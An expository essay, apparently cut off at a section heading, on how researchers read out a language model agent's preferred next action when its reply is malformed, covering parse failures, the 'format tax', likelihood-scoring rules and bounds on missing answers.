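# Can a language model's choice of next action be read out when its answer is malformed?

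## What would it mean for a model to prefer an action it fails to state properly?

A language model agent is a language model coupled to a program that carries out the actions the model selects, provided the selection arrives in a format the program can read. For example, an agent might have to work out how many days lie between 25 February and 10 March 2024. Its instructions require it to reply with exactly one JSON object, a short piece of structured text, that names one of three actions ("search", "calculate" or "answer"). A valid reply would be `{"action": "calculate"}`. Instead, the model writes a paragraph saying that 2024 is a leap year and that date arithmetic is easy to get wrong and requires care. The parser, the part of the program that extracts the action from the reply, finds no JSON object and returns an error.

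Instructions this strict are common. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) describes a system prompt that requires one JSON object per function call, with no surrounding prose. The failure also happens in practice. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark supplies the date question above, tested models that were told to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, wrote that they would call a tool but then almost never produced a valid call. Over 2,250 tasks, the smaller model made two calls and the larger made none. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the smaller model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the larger.

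In replies like these, the model may have settled on an action and only failed to state it in the correct format. To test this, we need to define "settled on", and the definition depends on how the model generates a reply.

### From prompt to parsed action

The model receives the prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token position. The model multiplies the final hidden state at the last position by a matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) writes this as softmax(**Wh**), where **h** is the hidden state and **W** is the matrix.

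Up to here nothing is random and the model has written nothing. Next, as *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) sets out for standard decoding, the software draws one token from the probabilities. It appends that token to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor per token:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

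When the reply is complete, it goes to the code around the model that builds prompts, processes answers and calls tools. This code, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness, includes the parser.

A preference could exist in the hidden states, in the token probabilities, or in the finished text as a person would read it. The format can fail at places that have little to do with any of these. In the running example, the three valid replies are identical up to the action's name. *ToolSpec* (2026), a paper on making tool calls faster, finds the same thing in real calls, where the schema fixes a large portion of the tokens in advance and only a small subset carries content. So one or two tokens express the choice, and all the others are format. If the first token drawn is "The" instead of an opening brace, the reply turns into prose,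 and the model may never reach the position where it would have chosen between "search", "calculate" and "answer".

*GameWorld* (2026), a benchmark of game-playing agents, sorts invalid actions into two groups. In the first, the model produces no executable call, typically because long reasoning hit the length limit or the output missed the required format. In the second, the call parses but specifies an action outside the allowed set, such as pressing a forbidden key. Even when the answer is well-formed, the harness can execute an action the model didn't choose. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the model intends to replace one occurrence of a function call, but the harness silently replaces every match.

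*ToolSpec* reports that Llama and Qwen2.5 instruct models follow the required schema more than 99% of the time. But when Sun and colleagues asked models of the same Llama line to reason first, almost none of their calls were valid. Format reliability therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a high score under one prompt is weak evidence of reliability under another.

### Preference as a distribution, relative to a readout

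A is the set of actions, here {search, calculate, answer}, and x is the context, which is everything the model has been given and has written so far. The next-action preference π_r(a | x) is a distribution over A that assigns each action a nonnegative number, with the numbers summing to 1. The subscript r is the readout, the procedure that produces these numbers. The preferred action is the one with the largest number.

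A model can prefer an action in this sense without wanting anything. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses "beliefs" and "preferences" only as operational descriptions of measured behaviour and internal representations.

Researchers use three main readouts. They can run the prompt many times and count the actions that the parser extracts from the written answers. They can also measure the likelihood of candidate answers, which *JET* (2026) computes by feeding each candidate's text to the model and recording the probability of every token, without sampling. Finally, they can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the action from hidden states.

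The subscript r is needed because the readouts don't always agree. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the probabilities of the first answer token with the text that models then wrote on multiple-choice questions. For instruction-tuned models (those further trained to follow instructions), the first-token readout matched the written answers poorly and was more sensitive to the prompt's format than they were.

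*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests ranking the readouts by treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its prompted behaviour as mere performance. That seems reasonable for knowledge of grammar, which is closer to what the paper studied, but it is harder to accept for agents, because their choices matter only once a program executes them.

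Even a sensible-looking readout can let the format back in. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, measure the preference for calling a tool over answering directly as

P(call) = p(tool token) / [p(tool token) + p(best other token)]

where the tool token is the special token that opens a call. With probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 the formula gives 0.75. But the "best other token" might begin a direct answer, or it might begin a sentence announcing that a call will follow. The formula counts both as not calling. For a model that likes to introduce its calls in prose, the number would come out low with a call on its way.

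### What the preferred action is not

Four other quantities get mistaken for the preferred action, and the experiments in this field differ in which one they measure.

A model's preferred action is easiest to distinguish from the best action. Okcu and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b, an open model, in a small text-rendered maze with four possible moves and a planner that identifies the optimal ones. At 98,310 points in the model's reasoning, they forced a choice among the four moves and took the most probable as the preferred action. It was optimal in 76.7% of cases and suboptimal in the rest. Well-formed answers can also contain bad actions. In *ROSE* (2026), a benchmark where models click on cells of an image, several models mostly produced valid commands and failed by selecting the wrong cells. The failure taxonomy in *UniACE* (2026) separates formally valid but illogical actions from parsing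 failures.

Whether a task needs an action is a different question from which action the model prefers, though the literature on tool use often confuses the two. Sun and colleagues made each model answer without tools and labelled a task "tool-necessary" if the model failed. A probe then predicted that label from hidden states with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96 across six open models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) This is good evidence that the hidden states carry information about whether a tool is needed, but not about which action the model favoured. The claim in the paper's title that agents "already know" when to call tools makes this distinction easy to miss.

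Cheng and colleagues measured whether a model needed a tool separately from whether it called the tool. They counted a tool as needed if the model got the question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. Across four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, need and action did not match on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator without needing it on 38.2% of the questions, while Llama-3.2-3B needed it but did not call it on 39.0%. Inferring these models' choices from a readout of need would therefore often have given the wrong answer.

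What a model believes about the situation, measured by what it reports or what a probe can decode, can also differ from what it chooses. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway. Even a perfectly rational agent can hold the same belief and choose differently, because choice also depends on what is at stake. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask models whether to test patients for kidney disease, and vary how bad each kind of error is said to be. If a missed case is twice as bad as a needless test, an agent that puts the probability of disease at 0.4 should test, because the threshold is one third. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half and the same agent should not test. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, warn against a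 related mistake, treating token probabilities as probabilities of events. A probability of 0.8 on the token "calculate" does not mean the model is 80% confident that the question calls for calculation.

The last question is whether the eventual answer will be correct. The agent in the example might overwhelmingly favour "answer" but forget the leap day and reply 13 when the right figure is 14. Correctness is also part of the labels for need just described. Both teams define need by whether the model gets the question wrong unaided, so a probe for need is largely a probe for future mistakes.

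### Clear or unclear preference, well-formed or malformed answer

A readout might give the three actions probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which is a sharp preference, or 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, which is a flat one. Both distributions have a top action, but in the flat one it barely leads the others. A common measure of sharpness is one minus the ratio of the distribution's entropy to the largest entropy possible. It is 0 when all actions are equally likely and 1 when a single action has all the probability. The sharp example scores about 0.44 and the flat one about 0.002. The threshold for a "clear" preference is a convention, so a study has to state its own.

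Whether the preference is clear and whether the answer is well-formed are separate facts, so there are four cases:

| | Well-formed answer | Malformed answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear preference** | Valid JSON naming "calculate"; nearly every rerun names it too | A paragraph of prose, but "calculate" dominates if an action name has to come next |
| **No clear preference** | Valid JSON naming "search"; a rerun could as easily name "answer" | A paragraph of prose, and the three actions stay roughly level if one has to come next |

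The lower left case is easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to reply that the two were equal or that it depends. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of replies were neutral. A format that permitted only two answers would have made all of those replies look like definite choices. The models were choosing between abstract values, not tool calls, and "it depends" is also only a written answer. Still, a required format can evidently produce a choice the model would not otherwise have made, as well as lose one.

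A malformed answer, and the parser error it triggers, can look the same whether or not the model had settled on an action. In the maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues tracked the model's preference as it reasoned. In the first tenth of the reasoning, the action the model would eventually take had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of an even split among four moves. By the final quarter, the average was 0.92. If a length limit had cut the reasoning off, which *GameWorld* lists as one cause of missing calls, the parser would have received unfinished prose whether the cut came early, when the model typically had no settled preference, or late, when it typically had a strong one.

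A malformed answer does not prove that the model had no preference. Psychologists and linguists have long distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone manages on a given occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) points out that researchers apply this distinction to language models almost entirely to discount their successes. Their failures should be treated with the same suspicion. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that a test's incidental demands can hide an ability, especially in weaker models. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a base model (one without instruction training) that could not answer a false-belief test in the required format but showed the relevant competence in the probabilities it gave to alternative completions.

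The opposite mistake is to assume that the model had a definite preference but failed to express it. A readout that has to return a distribution over three actions will nearly always have a top action. Suppose that when the agent begins its paragraph, the three action names have probabilities of 0.0008, 0.00015 and 0.00005. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the sharp distribution from above, although 99.9% of the probability was on other tokens. Probe results from hidden states need the same care. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, argues that information a probe can recover may play no part in the model's choice, and that a probe can find nothing even when the information is there.

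## How often does a malformed answer hide a usable choice?

The simplest way to look for a choice in a malformed answer is to read it. If a person can tell which action the text names, only the parser missed it, and the choice can be recovered without probabilities or hidden states. Researchers have mostly tried this on questions with known answers rather than on an agent's actions, and how much they recover varies widely with the model, the prompt and the grader.

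### A score of 0 out of 200

The clearest case comes from *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026). Strozzi fine-tuned (trained further) three small Qwen3.5 models on worked examples of skills such as spotting logical fallacies. Each model then attempted 200 test tasks twice, once with a written procedure for the relevant skill in the prompt and once without. On 167 tasks, a program searched the reply for a line of the form "ANSWER: X" and checked X. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, graded the other 33 tasks, which had free-form answers.

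Before fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 0 out of 200 both with and without the procedure, while the smaller 2-billion and 0.8-billion models scored 68.5% and 62.5% without it. Strozzi spot-checked the 4-billion model's replies and found step-by-step reasoning that reached the right answer but didn't reliably end with the required line. Strozzi then ran the model again and had Opus grade all 200 tasks. The model scored 85.0% without the procedure and 84.0% with it. A second grader from another company, GPT-5.4, scored it at 85.0% and 80.5%.

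The second run used newly generated replies, so we can't tell from it how many of the original 200 contained a correct answer. Missing answer lines also can't fully explain the score of zero, because Opus had already graded the 33 free-form tasks in the first run, and a model that is right about 85% of the time should have passed some of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Strozzi included for comparison, gives cleaner evidence because Opus regraded the same replies. Its score rose from 78.5% to 95.5% without the procedure and from 80.0% to 98.5% with it.

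The grader matters even more when measuring the gain from fine-tuning. Under the original grading, the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model scored 88.0% with the procedure, an apparent gain of 88 points. Strozzi points out that the model may have learned to write the answer line, may reason more reliably when its output has a fixed structure, or may have become better at applying the skill, and that such a gain doesn't separate these effects. When Opus graded every answer, the score rose from 84.0% to 98.5%, a gain of only 14.5 points.

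A tolerant grader removes most of the first component but can't separate the other two. Strozzi therefore measures the effect of the written procedure, which lowered the model's score by 1 point before fine-tuning and raised it by 6.5 points afterwards. Learning the format alone should raise scores equally with and without the procedure, so Strozzi takes the shift as evidence that the model learned to use the procedure, but doesn't quantify each component. That is reasonable, but the experiment has one training run per model and no comparison with generic fine-tuning. Training on any similar set of worked solutions might have produced the same shift.

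Much stronger models can fail in the same way. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models planning problems with four possible next steps: act, ask about a preference, ask about the objective, or relax a constraint. This is close to an agent's choice among actions. GPT-6 Astra correctly chose "relax" in all 720 tasks that called for it, but the checker rejected every reply because the field for the action that would follow was missing or empty. Some of the replies Li and colleagues inspected gave that action in a different field, and the prompt had not consistently specified where to put it.

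In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrapped its JSON in code fences, the marks that set off code in formatted text, in 501 of 540 first replies. The parser accepted only bare JSON, so it rejected these replies, although a person could have read the choices in them, good or bad.

### How common are malformed answers?

In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. The parser could not extract a verdict from 5,965 of 84,088 replies (7.09%). The rate varied widely by model: it was 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 28.4% for Qwen3 30B. In *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, Huynh and Pham (2026) found a similar spread when models had to assign one of four labels to Reddit posts. GPT-5.6 Luna failed to return a valid label on 15.1% of posts, while Claude Sonnet 5 always returned one with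 the same prompt.

Part of the explanation is how familiar the format is. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026), in *FIREBENCH*, tested 11 models on a mixture of common and deliberately unusual formats, and compliance ranged from 39.9% to 86.9%. The best model, GPT-4.1, always complied when asked to put its answer in `\boxed{}`, a common convention for maths answers. When the prompt asked for `\boxed[]` instead, it complied only 53% of the time, although the questions were no harder.

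Some of these failures hide no choice. Many of the replies Temkit could not parse were hedges that began with phrases such as "This depends on". The API models were also limited to 100 tokens, so some replies may have been cut off before reaching a verdict. A grader that must return "yes" or "no" for such a reply would be making the choice for the model.

A parser that matches too loosely can do more damage than one that returns no result, because its mistakes don't show up as errors. Temkit's first parser had broader patterns for "no" than for "yes" and checked the "no" patterns first. Correcting this reclassified 1,643 replies from "no" to "yes".

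In other experiments, models mostly follow the format but give wrong answers. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and put each new total inside answer tags. Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in the main experiment, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Format failures generally affected about a tenth of replies, too few to account for the decline in accuracy.

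Qwen3-8B failed more often, because it wrote sums such as "39 + 51 = 90" inside the tags. The answer, 90, is clear, but the experiment prohibited intermediate working, so accepting the 90 would give the model credit for a calculation it was not supposed to write out. Sinha and colleagues counted it as an error. When the task added ten numbers per turn, Gemma3 12B eventually filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process, and its format failures rose to 100%, which tolerant grading could do little to reduce.

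Counting every malformed answer as wrong combines failures that need different fixes. Suppose one model always gives a valid label and is right 80% of the time. Another gives a valid label 85% of the time and is right in 94% of those cases. Both score about 80%, but the first needs to choose labels more accurately, while the second may only need a better prompt or parser. Huynh and Pham scored invalid labels as wrong. They acknowledge that this conflates two kinds of failure and recommend reporting the parse rate alongside accuracy. They also warn that models sometimes refuse to classify posts about personal distress. A refusal is a third kind of failure, because the model may not have chosen a label.

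### The format tax

A required format can affect the answer itself as well as whether someone can read it. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) define the tax as a model's performance when it answers freely minus its performance when it must use a given format. They tested ten models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, and asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX.

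All six open models, which had 3 to 32 billion parameters, did worse on average, by between 0.9 points (Olmo 3.1 32B) and 6.6 points (Qwen3-8B). Among the closed models, GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained between 1.2 and 2.5.

These figures already come from tolerant grading. If a reply didn't parse, Lee and colleagues searched its text for the answer, and for maths they had a language model compare the reply with the solution. Switching from an extraction program to the language model cut the average maths tax from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the apparent decline in reasoning was correct answers that the program had missed.

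The remainder seems to be a real loss in accuracy. With constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format, the open models' share of valid replies rose from 55.7% to 92.2%. But their accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, still well below the 61.5% they achieved when answering freely. Most of the loss must therefore come from asking for a format, since making the answers well-formed did not reduce it.

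One likely reason is that the models write less. The structured reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of pairs, and the median difference across all pairs was 162 tokens. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, whether the reply got shorter or longer.

Separating the reasoning from the formatting recovers most of the loss. In the two-pass version, the model first answers with no formatting instructions, and a second call puts that answer into the required format. Qwen3-32B lost about 7 points on maths with one pass and gained about 2 with two. Two passes significantly improved accuracy over a single pass in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before the structured reply helped in 43 combinations but hurt in 11.

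### Is the format to blame, or the model's capacity?

In *Capacity, Not Format*, Fan (2026) argues that a format lowers a model's accuracy only when the task already uses most of the model's capacity. Fan gave models 100 hard maths problems with either a short prompt to think step by step or a long JSON template with fields for the known values, the approach and each verified step. A third prompt asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, to check whether the long instructions alone caused any loss of accuracy.

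| Accuracy (%) | Free answer | Detailed prose | JSON template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 |

Long instructions explain some of the drop for the two weaker models, but the JSON format explains more. The causes differ between Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Haiku reached the 2,048-token limit on 49% of its JSON replies. With a limit of 8,192 tokens it scored 84.0%, which leaves a gap of less than 5 points. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely helped.

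Fan reports no parse failures among the generated replies, but the scorer falls back on the last number in the text, so it could return a number even for a reply that stopped before finishing its answer. Of Haiku's 49 truncated replies, 45 were wrong. In an agent, many of these would presumably have been malformed and contained no final choice.

Requiring a format did not lower Haiku 4.5's score in Lee and colleagues' paper but lowered it by 36 points in Fan's, largely because the templates differed. Lee and colleagues asked for little more than a reasoning field and an answer field. When Fan tried a similarly light template, Haiku scored 90.3%, against 86.0% for free answers in the same batch, so neither paper found that a simple format hurt this model.

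Lee and colleagues conclude that recent closed models lose little or no accuracy when they must answer in a set format, but Fan replies that the tasks were too easy to reveal a loss. On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% when it had to answer in JSON. This drop is not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.09), and becomes significant only when Fan pools it with results from a second benchmark, in an analysis labelled as exploratory.

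This is weak evidence that formatting requirements lower frontier models' scores. The evidence that they don't lower Sonnet's is not entirely secure either, because Sonnet scored 60% and 63% in a later rerun with the heavy template. Fan attributes this to changes on the provider's servers, since Sonnet's other scores stayed stable.

It is also unclear what "capacity" means here. Sonnet and Haiku were almost equally accurate when answering freely, so task accuracy can't explain why the format hurt Sonnet less. Fan offers a better explanation, efficiency: on problems that both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. That fits the truncation well but doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's loss. Fan does find, across four models and four hard benchmarks, that JSON reduces accuracy more for models that score lower on the other benchmarks. The most plausible reading is that the format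 creates extra work and the model's capacity determines how much that work reduces accuracy. In either case, the remedy is to reason first and format afterwards, which recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's.

More explicit format instructions can also improve choices. When Li and colleagues spelled out exactly which fields a reply needed, Claude Sonnet 5 picked the right next step in 90.6% of tasks instead of 85.7%. GPT-6 Astra improved from 92.6% to 94.6%, even though all its replies parsed under both prompts. The study compared vaguer instructions with more explicit ones and had no free-form baseline, so it doesn't measure a format tax. But it does show that format instructions can affect which action a model favours. An action recovered from a malformed answer is the one the model favoured under those instructions, and it might have favoured another without them.

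### What happens if malformed answers are dropped?

Many evaluations discard replies that don't parse and compute percentages from the rest. Those percentages are accurate only if malformed answers reflect the same mix of choices as well-formed ones, which is doubtful because calling a tool usually requires strict JSON, while answering directly may require no format at all. If a model tends to make formatting errors in its tool calls, as the Llama models in Sun and colleagues' experiment did, discarding its malformed answers removes mainly cases in which it chose a tool, so it appears to prefer answering directly.

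Parse failures in the studies above varied with the prompt and the conversation history. Strozzi's answer-line program missed more correct answers when the prompt included the procedure, because the fine-tuned models then tended to state their conclusions within the narration. These misses made the procedure's benefit look 2 to 4.5 points smaller than it was. Temkit's failure rate was 9.71% when models judged an item in a fresh conversation and 6.29% after a history of mostly "no" verdicts.

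Without any assumption about the malformed answers, it is still possible to say how far off the result could be. Suppose an agent makes the same decision in 1,000 runs. The parser can read 700 replies, and 420 of those choose action A. Among the parsed replies, A's share is 60%. At one extreme, none of the other 300 runs favoured A, and its share is 420 / 1,000 = 42%. At the other, all of them did, and it is (420 + 300) / 1,000 = 72%. In general, if a fraction m of the answers is malformed and a fraction q of the rest choose A, then

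(1 − m)q ≤ share preferring A ≤ (1 − m)q + m

The width of this range equals the malformed rate, m, which is 30 percentage points here, so the data can't establish that the model chooses A in most runs. More runs would not narrow the range, because it comes from missing answers rather than sampling error.

Comparisons between two conditions are more sensitive to missing answers, since answers can be missing from both conditions. Temkit measured whether a history of similar verdicts shifts the next one and found a small effect of −0.17 standard deviations. Filling in the unparsed replies in the two most extreme ways gave −0.025 and −0.32. The effect is negative in both cases, but it could be negligible or nearly twice as large. As Temkit says, neither extreme is likely, because every missing answer would have to shift the effect in the same direction.

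Reading the malformed answers narrows the range. Suppose a careful grader finds a clear choice in 200 of the 300, and 150 of those are A. If the grader is right, A's share is now between 57% and 67%, which makes it the majority choice. The other 100 replies might be hedges or unfinished sentences. Some of those runs may have had no preference to recover, and those should be put in a separate category instead of being counted toward any action.

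## Can actions be scored or forced instead of written freely?

When a careful grader can't find an action in a malformed answer, researchers can still get one from the model. They can score the text of each action in the action set without letting the model write anything. They can also write the beginning of the reply themselves, up to the point where an action has to come next, or block every token that would break the format. All of these methods can return an action even when the model had no preference, so the returned action doesn't necessarily show what the model preferred.

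### Scoring the text of each action

Likelihood scoring adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of an action's text. If the text a consists of the tokens a₁ to aₙ, its score is

log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

P(a | x) is the probability that the reply begins with this text, whatever comes afterwards. Dividing it by the total for all the actions gives a next-action preference:

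π(a | x) = P(a | x) / Σ P(b | x), summed over every action b in the action set

Roboticists adopted this method early, partly to avoid malformed answers. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) describe SayCan, a system for a kitchen robot with a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge". They observed that a language model writing freely sometimes proposed skills the robot didn't have, or used wording that was hard to parse into steps. SayCan therefore uses the model to score the fixed descriptions. It multiplies each score by a separate estimate of the chance that the robot can carry out the skill at that moment, and executes the skill with the highest product. If no apple is in view, SayCan won't choose "pick up the apple", even if the language model scores it highest.

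Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, used the same scores to let LLaMA-7B choose moves in the cooking game Overcooked and in a simulated household. They found that longer actions tended to score lower, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. For example, "pick up the tomato" has more tokens than "serve the dish", so it could score lower even when it was the right move.

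### Correcting for length and wording

The usual remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization*, a short guide to these scores, points out that the result then depends on how a model splits text into tokens. EleutherAI's evaluation software divides by the number of bytes instead.

Tan and colleagues noticed a different problem with per-token averaging. Their model's tokenizer split "chop" into "ch" and "op". The probability of "ch" varied between 0 and 20% depending on the situation, but "op" followed "ch" with a probability of 90 to 99%. The second token hardly changes the word's total log-probability but doubles the number of tokens it is divided by. With probabilities of 0.10 and 0.95, "chop" has a total probability of 0.095, but its per-token average is equivalent to one token with probability 0.31. Tan and colleagues preferred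 to divide by the number of words.

Recent papers disagree on whether dividing by length corrects length bias. According to *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), dividing by the number of characters removes the bias. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* finds that dividing by length often overcorrects and favours long answers. It proposes a score based on an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be.

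Length is only part of the problem, because some wordings are rare whatever the question. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, give the example of a person who wants to submerge himself in water and must choose between a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but a language model gives much of its probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. An agent's actions can suffer in the same way if the model would rather write "compute" than "calculate". Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing the text's probability after the question with its probability after a short neutral context x₀, such as "the answer is:":

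corrected score = log P(a | x) − log P(a | x₀)

The simplest option, first-token scoring, scores each candidate only by the probability of its first token, p(a₁ | x). It needs a single run of the model, but works only if the candidates start with different tokens. Multiple-choice tests usually ensure this by labelling the options A, B, C and D.

These rules can easily disagree. Suppose candidate A is one token with probability 0.02, and candidate B is three tokens with probabilities 0.05, 0.6 and 0.5. In a neutral context, suppose A's text has a probability of 0.04 and B's has 0.003.

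| Scoring rule | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability | 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015 | A |
| Per-token average, converted back to a probability | 0.02 | 0.015^(1/3) ≈ 0.25 | B |
| First token only | 0.02 | 0.05 | B |
| Probability relative to the neutral context | 0.5 | 5 | B |

Rescaled to sum to 1, the totals give A a preference of 57%, while the per-token averages give it about 7% for the same model and prompt.

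On benchmarks, researchers can pick whichever rule finds the most correct answers, but the best rule changes from one benchmark to the next. Holtzman and colleagues' results for the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, include a win for each:

| Accuracy (%) | Total probability | Per-token average | Corrected for wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
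| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |
| OpenBookQA (science facts) | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |

An agent's preferences can't be checked against a set of correct answers, since a model can prefer a bad action, so the choice of scoring rule can determine the result. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) compared the values that eight models expressed in a standard 40-item questionnaire with values inferred from scored responses. The correlation was 0.31 with summed log-probabilities and close to zero with per-token averages. The paper's main conclusion, that the two methods agree poorly, held under both rules, but the size of the correlation depended on which rule was used.

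A reasonable way to choose a rule for an agent is to check which rule's top action best matches the action the model writes on prompts where its answers are well-formed. The chosen rule still might not work on prompts where the answers are malformed.

### What is a preference worth if it comes from 3.5% of the probability?

In the example, A and B have a combined probability of 0.035, so 96.5% of the probability is on replies that begin with neither. The rescaled preference of 57% for A is correct only as A's share of the replies that begin with A or B. Many of the other replies may be sentences that lead up to a choice. If they all ended in A, A's overall share would be 98.5%, and if none did, it would be 2%.

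Counting alternative spellings can also reverse a lead this small. If the model gives another 0.01 to B's name with a capital letter, and the parser would accept either spelling, B's total rises to 0.025 and overtakes A.

A ranking of the allowed answers can still be useful when the model gives them all low probability. In *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's most probable first token was a valid option label only 2.4% of the time. But when they compared only the labels, the most probable one was correct on 97.1% of questions.

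The same readout did badly with Gemma-2-9B, scoring 31.8%. The model could clearly answer the questions, since it scored 98.1% once the prompt told it to reply only with one of the options. The rescaled probabilities alone can't show whether a model is in Llama's position or Gemma's, so a study that reports such preferences should also report the total probability of the action set. If that total is close to 1, the rest of the distribution can hardly change the result, but if it is 3.5%, the ranking needs support from another readout.

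### Should the score or the written answer count?

The case for trusting scores over words comes from linguistics. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy compared reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions about language. They tested three Flan-T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters and three models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 line. One experiment used 395 sentence pairs. The direct method compared, for example, the probabilities of "arrow" and "interview" after "The archer released the". The other methods asked the model which of the two words was more likely to come next, then compared the probabilities of those words after the question.

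The two methods gave different results, which wouldn't happen if the models could report their own predictions perfectly. The direct method generally did at least as well as asking questions, and the two agreed less as the questions moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a model's failure to answer such a question isn't conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

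The experiment doesn't settle which readout to trust for agents, though. An agent's first-token probabilities don't necessarily show which action it would choose, especially if it normally writes a paragraph before choosing, whereas next-word probabilities are by definition the correct measure of what word a model predicts after a sentence.

*My Answer is C* (2024) measured how often the top-scoring first token differed from the written answer in six instruction-tuned Llama 2, Mistral and Mixtral models. It used 414 opinion-survey questions and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. On the survey, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and in 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter one. On MMLU, they differed in 9.0% to 51.4% of cases, depending on the model.

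Refusals explain part of the gap. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" category, but first-token scoring still assigned it an answer to each. In another case, the first-token result was copied from the prompt. When the instructions included a sample question with "Answer: C", C had the top first-token score for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, while the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

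Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found that Gemma 7B's first-token choice differed from its written answer on 56.8% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 30.2% by first-token score and 50.8% by written answer. The mismatch arose partly because Gemma usually began its replies by repeating the word "Answer:" before giving the option letter. Wang and colleagues therefore scored the third token for Gemma, and the second for Llama 2, which always began with a space. This helped slightly, but the written answers still changed less than the scored ones when the researchers reordered the options or introduced typos.

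Mistral 7B, which usually started with the option letter, had a mismatch of only 10.2%, and its two readouts were about equally accurate and stable. First-token scores therefore seem to work when the model was about to answer at that position, which is often not the case for malformed answers.

Training a model to write its answers in the required format doesn't necessarily make its scores reliable either. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) fine-tuned very small models to write the correct option's label. The models got better at this, but using them to rank the full text of the candidate answers gave consistently lower accuracy. So when a score disagrees with a well-formed answer, the reason may only be that training improved the model's written answers more than its scores.

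### Writing the start of the reply

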